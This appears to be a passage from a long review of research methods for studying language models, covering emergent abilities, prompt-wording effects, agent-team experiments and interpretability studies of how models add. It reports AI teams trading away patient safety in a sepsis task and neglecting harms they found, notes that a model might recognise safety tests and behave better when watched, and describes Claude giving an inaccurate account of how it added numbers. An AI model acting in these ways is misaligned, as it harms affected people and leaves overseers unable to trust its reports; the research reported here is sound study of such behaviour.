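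Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The score is then *p*^10, which is 0.1% when *p* is 0.5, 2.8% at 0.7, 35% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.99.

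Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, showed that this could not be the whole explanation. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each network size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training examples. At many sizes, the networks split into one group that did well and another that did badly. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error.

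The share of networks that succeeded rose mostly gradually with size, although none succeeded below a minimum size. Someone who trained only one network at each size could therefore find a jump or a steady climb, depending on luck. As with Newell's learning curve, the average can rise smoothly even though few runs are close to it.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during training in Pythia, a family of small language models with ten training runs at each size. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models. The researchers also linked the jumps to changes inside the network. But "abruptly" here means between one saved copy of the model and the next, and the copies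 were usually 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000, so saving them more often might reveal a gradual improvement.

By November 2026 the original question no longer had a single answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. The answer also depends on whether a researcher follows one training run or the average of many, and whether "sudden" means over a small increase in model size or over a short stretch of training. Users can experience gradual and sudden improvement at once. In January the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that new models had got "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", so that much harder coding problems suddenly became possible to solve.

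This dispute went better than Newell might have expected. Zhao and colleagues tested the scoring explanation directly, and Baherwani and colleagues then confirmed and extended their finding about random variation between runs. The main gap is in the evidence about larger models. Training even a medium-sized model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues reset parts of existing ones instead, and nobody knows how much of the jumps in the largest models is due to chance.

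### Which method is the model using?

Newell's warning never to average over methods applies to training runs too. Zhao and colleagues also taught networks to turn statements into questions, using practice questions that fitted two different rules. The English rule turns "My unicorn that doesn't sleep does move" into "Does my unicorn that doesn't sleep move?" A network might instead learn to move whichever auxiliary verb comes first, which works on simple sentences but produces nonsense here.

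On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each had learned one rule or the other. Three-layer networks scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. If 70 out of 100 six-layer networks learned the English rule and 30 learned the other, their average score would also be 70%, even though each network would score either 100% or 0%.

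A single model can also change methods when the wording of a prompt changes. In 2022 researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to maths problems made the same models write out their working and get more answers right. Developers have since trained many models to work this way.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured how much a problem's wording matters when the model has to show its working every time. They took 500 problems from each of three standard tests, had one language model reword them and another check that the answers hadn't changed, and gave all the versions to eight models. One problem asked for the total thickness of four books. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, correctly answered 188 mm, and did so again when the question was more polite or addressed to an artist. When a longer version also asked for the thickness of individual books, Phi-4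 replied that it didn't have enough information.

Altering only the white space also turned 11.7% of correct answers across all the models into wrong ones, and breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions did the same to 48.9%. The same kinds of rewording tended to cause errors in different models, so the errors were not just noise.

Phi-4 scored 93.4% on a test of school maths, but it got only 38.2% of the problems right in every wording. Much of this drop comes from requiring a correct answer to every version of a problem. Thakur and colleagues put the average number of rewordings at about 13 in one place and 20 in another. A model with a 93.4% chance of getting each version right, independently of the others, would get an original and 13 rewordings all right only 38% of the time (0.934^14). So the result doesn't mean that an unlucky choice of wording would cut Phi-4's score to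 38%.

Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models depend most on the wording, but those models have more correct answers to lose. Phi-4 kept 41% of its correct answers through every rewording, while Mistral-7B, which scored 48.4% on the original problems, kept only 6%.

These were fairly small models, but wording can still affect newer ones. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of the alien creatures that models invent. Average scores for Mistral Large 4, released in 2026, ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings of the request. This is an extreme case, because its scores moved further from those on the original wording than any other model's did, and it gave only ten answers per rewording. Reports of this kind often cite extremes. For example, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an older result showing a spread of up to 56 percentage points for GPT-3.5 across prompt formats,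 but the median spread was 6.4 points.

Averaging over several wordings is fairer than relying on one, because rewording can change which model scores best, according to earlier research described in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). But the average can hide differences in how the model solves problems. Suppose one wording leads a model to recall answers, so it gets all the familiar problems right and 20% of the new ones. Another wording leads it to work the answers out, so it gets 60% of both right. If half of the problems are familiar, the model scores 60% with either wording, and so 60% on average, even though it solves only 20% of new problems with the first wording.

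Thakur and colleagues recorded which answers changed but not how the models reached them, so their results can't show how often this happens. To investigate, a researcher could compare familiar problems with new ones, as McCoy and colleagues did with ciphers. The models' written working might also help, but the researcher would need to check it against the pattern of errors, much as Siegler checked children's reports against their response times.

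### Two studies of agent teams

Newell's other complaint was that experimenters did too little to connect their results. Research on teams of AI agents (language models that use tools and act over many steps) is a good place to look for the same problem because it is new and moving fast. In April 2026, Shen, Zhu and colleagues reported in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams achieved business goals better than single agents did but met ethical and safety standards less well. Two more studies followed in October and November.

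Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs built by teams had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs built by single agents. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

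Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program and were less likely to test the whole or fix the harm they found. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. But the language model that labelled these behaviours had access to the outcome of each run, which may have biased its labels. The link was also much weaker in the news task.

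In Paliskara and colleagues' study, each agent acted for a different person, and the agents had to share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result on the budget task, while a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64%.

| | Srinivasan and colleagues | Paliskara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
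| Goals | One task for the whole team | A separate request from each user |
| Tasks | Sepsis program, news recommender, ten consulting proposals | Computing budget, merging code, clinic appointments, group orders and bookings |
| Varied | Single agent or team, messaging, reviews, responsibility for safety, written safety rules, model | Single agent or team, messaging, number of users, limits on resources, instructions, model |
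| Held fixed | One manager and eight coders in the software tasks, all using the same model | One agent per user in every team |
| Models | Five Anthropic models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-max |
| Score | Safety or ethics of the finished product | How well the group's requests were met |

Both teams of researchers described their methods in enough detail for a reader to see exactly how the experiments differ, and they differ in almost everything. They share no model, task or score, so nobody can combine the sizes of the gaps or work out why one is larger. The two studies had no condition in common even though both came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program.

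Teams usually did worse in both studies, and since the tasks and models were so different, this pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one experiment. Concluding that teams need a leader would be riskier, because the leaders had different roles. In the sepsis task, the leader was a coder with authority to change anyone's work for the sake of safety, which helped most reliably when the manager also wrote a safety document. In the budget task, an extra agent with no jobs of its own directed the others, which also helped.

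But when Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and bookings with a "lead" who alone could complete the purchase, Opus 5 teams honoured the key request 47.4% of the time, compared with 45.5% in reruns without changes. Requiring agents to read their messages before checking out raised this to 73.1%. Concluding that "leaders help" would group together three arrangements that have little in common except the name.

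The results also don't support a general claim that communication helps. Messaging raised the Opus 5 teams' result on the budget task from 7% to 30%, but in the clinic, where agents could also share information through patient notes, the teams succeeded more often without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%).

The two studies suggest an experiment that would connect them. Paliskara and colleagues suspect that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities in the budget task, which is close to what Srinivasan and colleagues found in the sepsis task. Someone could run the budget task with a shared goal or separate goals, with and without a leader, using the same model in all four conditions. Srinivasan and colleagues had already made a similar link by reusing the sepsis and news data from Shen and colleagues, so their results bear directly on the earlier ones.

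### Prompting as a science

Such an experiment would be much easier to run on models than on people. A researcher can give exact copies of a model the same problem with one word changed, and earlier trials won't affect later ones. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports tests on 3.24 million combinations of prompts and examples, about 22 times the number of decisions in the public goods experiment. At this scale, researchers can sample a large design space of wordings instead of picking one for convenience.

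Holtzman and Tan think many researchers have wrongly dismissed prompting as a collection of tricks. They distinguish prompt engineering, the search for whatever wording gets the best score, from prompt science, in which researchers vary the wording to test a claim that could turn out false. On this view, a model's sensitivity to small changes is useful because it helps researchers find out what the model responds to. Prompting can also help them decide what to look for inside a model. Researchers noticed that language models copy earlier text, for example, before they identified the components involved.

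Like the historical defence of experiments, this argument works better for finding phenomena than for finding mechanisms. The discovery that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improves answers was important, but it doesn't explain how the model produces the steps or why they help. Holtzman and Tan largely accept this. They think prompting is best at revealing what a model can do, and want researchers to combine it with studying models' internals. Like Platt, though, they argue mostly from successes, without counting the prompting studies that found nothing useful.

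Repeating a test many times also has limits. Testing a thousand copies of one model is more like testing one person a thousand times than testing a thousand people. Tests with teams of agents also take a lot of compute. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once each, with teams of Opus 5 agents that can message one another, takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

Models also go out of date quickly. The two team studies appeared a month apart and both used Anthropic's models, but they had no model in common. If a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on it. Researchers can avoid this by using models with public weights (the numbers set in training), since anyone can keep a copy.

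Being studied may change how language models behave, although Holtzman and Tan wrote in 2025 that the models "do not suffer from observer effects". Models learn from text that can include descriptions of famous tests, so a model might recognise the story of Sally and Anne and give the expected answer without working out what Sally believes. A model might also recognise a safety test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Rerunning the same test would not reveal the problem, because every copy of the model could recognise the test too.

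## Do findings from inside trained models add up to a mechanism?

Someone who has only a model's answers must infer its method from them, as psychologists do. With the weights as well, they can read every number the model computes on the way to an answer, change any of them, and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use this access to try to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations.

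Researchers have remarkably good access to the inside of a trained model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), compare it to that of a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. But researchers still usually don't know how a model does what it does. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a whole language model could be written as a single enormous formula, and that this complete description would be useless for explaining why the model behaves as it does in a particular case. The wiring diagram of the 6502 processor was likewise complete but didn't explain the processor's behavior.

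Addition is a good test of whether researchers can do better, because several teams have studied how language models add, sometimes in the same models. One of these is GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021. Given "36+59=", GPT-J represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and updates these lists in 28 layers. Each layer has 16 attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and 16,384 neurons, which process the information at each token. The answer comes from the list at the last token, the equals sign.

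### Probing, ablation and patching

Probing means training a second, simple model to predict some property from a network's activity. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained probes on activity from Meta's Llama3-8B to pick the right answer to an arithmetic problem out of 1,000 possibilities. The probes succeeded only at the last token, and only from layer 16 onwards, which shows roughly where the answer becomes available.

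But a network may contain information it doesn't use. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean that the pond represents the word. Similarly, each number in a sum produces its own pattern of activity in the model, so a probe could probably learn to tell whether the first number is a perfect square, even though addition doesn't require that fact.

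Ablation tests whether a component matters by setting its activity to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checking whether the model gets worse. Nikankin and colleagues set everything in Llama3-8B to its average except a chosen set of components, or circuit. On a scale where the whole model scores 1 and a model with everything averaged scores 0, the circuit scored 0.96 across the four basic arithmetic operations. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep the score high. But ablation doesn't show what these neurons do, and it can mislead in the same way as the search for *Donkey Kong* transistors.

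Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. Suppose researchers run a model on 36 + 59 and save one component's activity at the first number. They then run the model on 21 + 59 and insert the saved activity. If the model answers 95 instead of 80, that activity carries what the model uses to identify the first number. This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the researchers predicted a particular new answer. But patching only shows where information passes, and several operations could be using it there. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the result can also depend on which second input researchers choose and how they measure success.

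Researchers usually average the effects of patching over many problems and leave out the problems the model gets wrong. This reduces noise, but it breaks Newell's rule against averaging over methods. If a model had a special way of adding round numbers, the average would hide it.

### Adding on a clock

Early work on how networks add studied small networks trained only on modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock: five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reviews this work. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that one-layer networks could solve problems they had not seen in training when they had learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle. The next year, Nanda and colleagues proposed that such a network adds angles, a method that others later named the Clock. On a clock face, nine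 is at 270 degrees and five is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

Also in 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that some of these networks used a different method, called the Pizza. Roughly, the network finds the direction halfway between the two numbers, here 210 degrees, and doubles the angle to get 420. Both methods give two o'clock, so correct answers can't show which one a network uses, but its mistakes might. The point halfway between two numbers on opposite sides of the circle is the centre, which has no direction, so a network that used the Pizza method with only one circle would have trouble with those pairs.

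Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for something similar in three general language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In all three, the activity for a number *a* was close to a combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first quantity places the numbers along a line, and each cosine and sine pair places them around a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a helix, because a line and a circle together make one.

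On the circle with a period of 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle with a period of 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and they add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

To find out whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the activity their formula predicted instead of the real activity. They compared it with a standard statistical summary that keeps the nine directions in which the real activity varies most. The table shows how much each kind of patch raised the model's score for the right answer, at the layer where it worked best:

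| Task | Real activity | Nine-direction summary | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Is *a* odd or even? | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix kept 86% of the effect of the real activity, clearly more than the summary did. It did worse than the summary on three of the other tasks, so GPT-J probably represents something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

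Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers turn this into an answer. Patching 17 of the 448 attention heads had 80% of the effect of patching them all. Kantamneni and Tegmark identified many of the parts and their order, but they could not work out how the neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce the new helix, which is the step that does the addition. They suspect that the neurons use identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they could not find this calculation in the model.

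### Rules of thumb

A few months earlier, Nikankin and colleagues had concluded instead that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favour some answers over others. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active on subtraction problems whose answers are between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those answers. On 226 − 68, a second neuron might favour answers ending in 8, which would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a third might favour answers between 155 and 165. The only answer favoured by all three would be 158, although none of them computes it.

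Nikankin and colleagues found a recognisable rule for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. This test was fairly generous, since they wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons and counted a 60% overlap as a match. They also tested the rules by ablation. When they removed all the neurons for a rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29%, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Then, for each problem, they used the rules to predict which neurons it needed and removed those. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons belonging to other rules.

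In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong had more of these neurons on average, but the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The researchers had expected the model to make mistakes on problems that too few rules applied to.

A third account, *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), presents a way to trace a model's steps on a single prompt. The researchers first train a substitute for the model's neurons, made of millions of features. A feature is a pattern in the network's activity that they take to stand for one property, such as "this number ends in 6". Few features are active at once, which makes them easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence one another and the answer.

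Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They found two main parallel paths when the model added 36 and 59. On one path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. On the other, features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Together the two paths give 95.

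There is a mathematical reason to expect an intermediate step like "6 plus 9". Suppose a feature adds up a contribution *f*(*a*) from the first number and *g*(*b*) from the second, and is active when the total is positive. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This is impossible, because

[*f*(1) + *g*(4)] + [*f*(2) + *g*(3)] = [*f*(1) + *g*(3)] + [*f*(2) + *g*(4)].

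If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must also be positive. This also holds for a single neuron, so the model can't add two separate numbers in one step.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the opposite of their normal values. When they did this to the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened, the path for the approximate size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. They warn readers not to make too much of the exact numbers.

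The same features are also active when the prompt doesn't ask for a sum. The "6 plus 9" feature is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

The researchers also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught at school. The graph showed no such procedure. Siegler could check children's reports only against their response times and visible behaviour, but the researchers could look at Claude's calculation.

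### Three methods or one?

The three accounts don't conflict simply because the models differ. Kantamneni and Tegmark and Nikankin and colleagues both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

The papers seem to describe some of the same things in different words. If a neuron is active when the answer ends in 8, Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark could say that it responds to one position on the circle with a period of 10. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves of this kind to the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons, the fitted values worked about 75% as well as the real ones. Ameisen and colleagues think their features show more and less precise versions of the Clock method. But some of their features, such as those for sums that begin with 95, don't fit waves of this kind.

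The accounts differ more seriously about how the parts work together. In the Clock method, the model builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. In a bag of heuristics, many neurons push independently towards the right answer, in no particular order. The graph for Claude falls between the two because it consists of heuristics, but later ones build on earlier ones. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "graph of heuristics".

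Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence that GPT-J's later layers can use a helix for the sum. In some layers, patching in this helix worked better than patching in a statistical summary with 27 directions. This is weaker evidence that the model computes the sum by adding angles, because a set of neurons that all favoured 95 might also leave activity that matches the position of 95 on each circle. Settling this would require explaining the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not.

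"Algorithm or heuristics?" would fit on Newell's list of oppositions, and it may turn out like serial versus parallel search. Researchers agree that these models represent a number's size and its last digit in partly separate ways, but they disagree about how the models combine the two. Calling the process an algorithm or a set of heuristics won't settle that disagreement.

### Explanations that fit equally well

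In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether two incompatible explanations could both pass the usual tests. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and answer 1 if either holds. Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps of these two methods. In a test similar to patching, they changed a step in the method, made the matching change in the network, and compared the outputs. The outputs matched perfectly for both methods, and each method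 matched in several different places in the same network.

They also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves and then interpreting those parts. Many parts reproduced the network's answers without error, and each had several valid interpretations.

One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activity is the sum of two inputs, each either 0 or 1. If we count any activity above 0.5 as "on", the neuron detects whether at least one input is 1. If we count only activity above 1.5, it detects whether both are. The neuron's activity alone doesn't determine which threshold to use.

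XOR has only four possible inputs, so a false explanation has few chances to fail. A language model can be tested on far more inputs, which should eliminate many false explanations, but it also has far more groups of components that might fit, and nobody can check them all. The result shows that more than one explanation can pass these tests, though it doesn't show that the accounts of addition are wrong.

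Features have a similar problem. Hu and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, say that the features researchers extract are only one way to divide up a model's activity. The division also depends on how many features the researchers ask for. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but each feature covered only some of the cases. When they trained larger sets of features, the features became more specific.

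Many researchers regard this as a sign that they haven't found the true features yet. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether there is a single true set. A biologist can study an animal's organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the one real level of the mechanism. On this view, narrow and broad features may similarly both be right, and researchers should choose the ones that help them predict or control what they care about.

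That changes how we should interpret the dispute about addition, since a helix and a collection of neurons could be descriptions of the same mechanism at two levels. It doesn't resolve the XOR case, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of detail, and these still differed on which steps the network takes or where it takes them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a unique explanation underlies a model's behavior, and they set a stricter standard for finding it. An explanation must match the model's activity at each layer as well as its outputs. This would probably rule out some of the rival explanations of XOR. But they also want explanations to be short, and the more closely an explanation has to match every layer, the closer it may come to being as long as a full description of the network.

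### Parts that make up for each other

Another weakness of ablation is that the rest of the network may compensate for the part removed. Suppose an attention head adds 4 points to the score of the right answer. When researchers remove it, a later component's contribution rises from 1 point to 4. The score falls by only 1 point, so the head looks much less important than it was. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda found this kind of compensation in language models. According to Hu and colleagues, when researchers removed attention heads, later components made up for part of the loss, by an amount that varied from input to input.

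Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, concluding that a part is essential when it isn't. When neuroscientists temporarily silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird immediately sings badly, but if they destroy the region, the bird recovers its song. The region looked essential because its sudden silencing disturbed other regions that depended on it.

Researchers can partly address this problem in a neural network by measuring each component's direct and total effects. The direct effect is the component's own contribution to the answer, and the total effect also includes what later components do with its output. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the two to divide GPT-J's layers into those that build the sum and those that read it out. But the total effect they measured still includes any compensation by later components.

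### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published examples from the successful cases and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

Ameisen and colleagues give more exact figures for a smaller research model with 18 layers. When they replaced its neurons with features, it predicted the same next token as the original about half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions. For a single prompt, they can correct the substitute's output to match the original's exactly, but the corrections are unexplained numbers. In one representative graph, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt, and the rest started from these corrections. They then usually remove nine-tenths of the graph to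 make it readable, which loses about another 20% of the behaviour explained.

The graphs also don't explain why the model's attention heads draw information from some parts of the prompt rather than others. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly answered B. The graph showed that the model answered B because it had internally marked that option as correct, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right year. That step happened in the attention heads, and the method takes their attention patterns as given. Newell complained of a similar gap in the work of Atkinson and Shiffrin, who described the mind's memory stores but had no theory of what controlled their use.

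These figures are from March 2025, and researchers have since learned more about which findings they can rely on. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whom Hu and colleagues cite, compared sets of features from separate training runs. Individual features often changed from run to run, but the overall space they occupied stayed much the same, so researchers can have more confidence in the space than in any one feature. But Hu and colleagues still think the field lacks a general method for getting from such findings to a mechanism.

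### From a finding to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose five principles, based partly on mistakes that neuroscientists made earlier:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis that could be wrong.
2. Distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses.
3. Distinguish evidence that a component matters from evidence of what it does.
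4. Work out how the components depend on one another.
5. Find out what stays the same across tasks, models and training runs, then reconsider the original choice of what to study.

They add that every result depends on how researchers measured it. The arithmetic studies, for example, gave the models different prompts. Nikankin and colleagues used the bare problem, Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions because the models did better with them, and the Anthropic researchers put "calc:" in front.

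The work on addition does well on the first two principles. Between them, the three teams studied neurons, features and patterns across many neurons, and Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether their pattern could account for individual neurons. They also showed that GPT-J uses the helix. Removing it from the model's activity did about as much harm as removing all the activity at that point.

The evidence on the third principle is more mixed. The best evidence comes from the journal citation. If the feature stands for "6 plus 9", replacing it with "9 plus 9" should change the last digit of the year from 5 to 8 and leave the other digits alone, and it did. Few other explanations would predict exactly that. But the same reasoning failed when the model answered 91 instead of 92.

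Hu and colleagues illustrate the fourth principle with a mouse experiment. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show which movement is coming. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the wait ended. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing one side alone. In Claude, suppressing the last-digit path left the size path mostly intact, so the two seem to work fairly independently. Nobody has explained as well how the two paths combine, or how the model recognises that a journal citation calls for addition.

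On the fifth principle, all three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied had helices, although the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B. Ameisen and colleagues found the same two paths in Claude and in their 18-layer model. But all these models treat a number like 36 as a single token. Google's Gemma-2-9B splits it into two tokens, 3 and 6, so it must do something extra to combine them.

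The findings on addition build on one another, and they come closer to a mechanism than most of the psychology Newell heard about in 1972. They form what Craver would call a sketch, with a known gap in the middle. Hu and colleagues' principles helped researchers find that gap, but they don't include a way to decide when an explanation is complete enough.

Addition is also an especially easy case. Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 problems and see exactly what it responded to. When they had only examples of ordinary text, they often made mistakes, such as taking the "6 plus 9" feature for one that represented any sum ending in 5. They expect to do worse with the many features involved in refusing a request, because nobody can list all the requests a model might refuse.

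## Which strategies could give a mechanistic account of a large trained model?

Researchers disagree about how to get from a partial account of addition to an account of a whole model. Some have gone back to networks small enough to explain completely, or trained new ones that are easier to interpret. Others test their tools on models with a known secret, or look for general laws of learning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has stopped aiming for the full mechanism. Leading AI companies are building agents that could take over much of the research.

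### Small networks and sparse ones

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit, thinks researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a small algorithmic task. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. GPT-J, one of the models in the addition studies, has about 190 million times as many.

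ARC wants to explain everything a network does. Researchers at OpenAI tried to explain only one behaviour at a time, and they changed the network to make this easier. In an ordinary network, a neuron connects to thousands of others and contributes to many unrelated behaviours. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

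They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. It froze every other component at its average activity and required the circuit to give the right answer a typical probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues instead removed only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

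The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small units) and 9 connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. A second has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. This account includes the parts, their operations and their order, with no steps missing between input and output.

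Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, since a list inside another list needs two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a second head tests whether the average exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the inner list continues until there are forty tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit, then found it in the complete model. They also made the model close a plain list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the mistake with long lists.

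Predicting a new mistake is much better evidence for a mechanism than reproducing correct answers. But Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and they chose tasks that looked simple. They also knew which task they were explaining. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues thought it would be hard to trace the circuit without examples of the task.

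A bigger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and do not expect them ever to match the best ordinary models. The method therefore can't produce readable replacements for the models people use, though it might still help explain those models.

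One way to do that is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same things, but don't establish that they use the same circuit.

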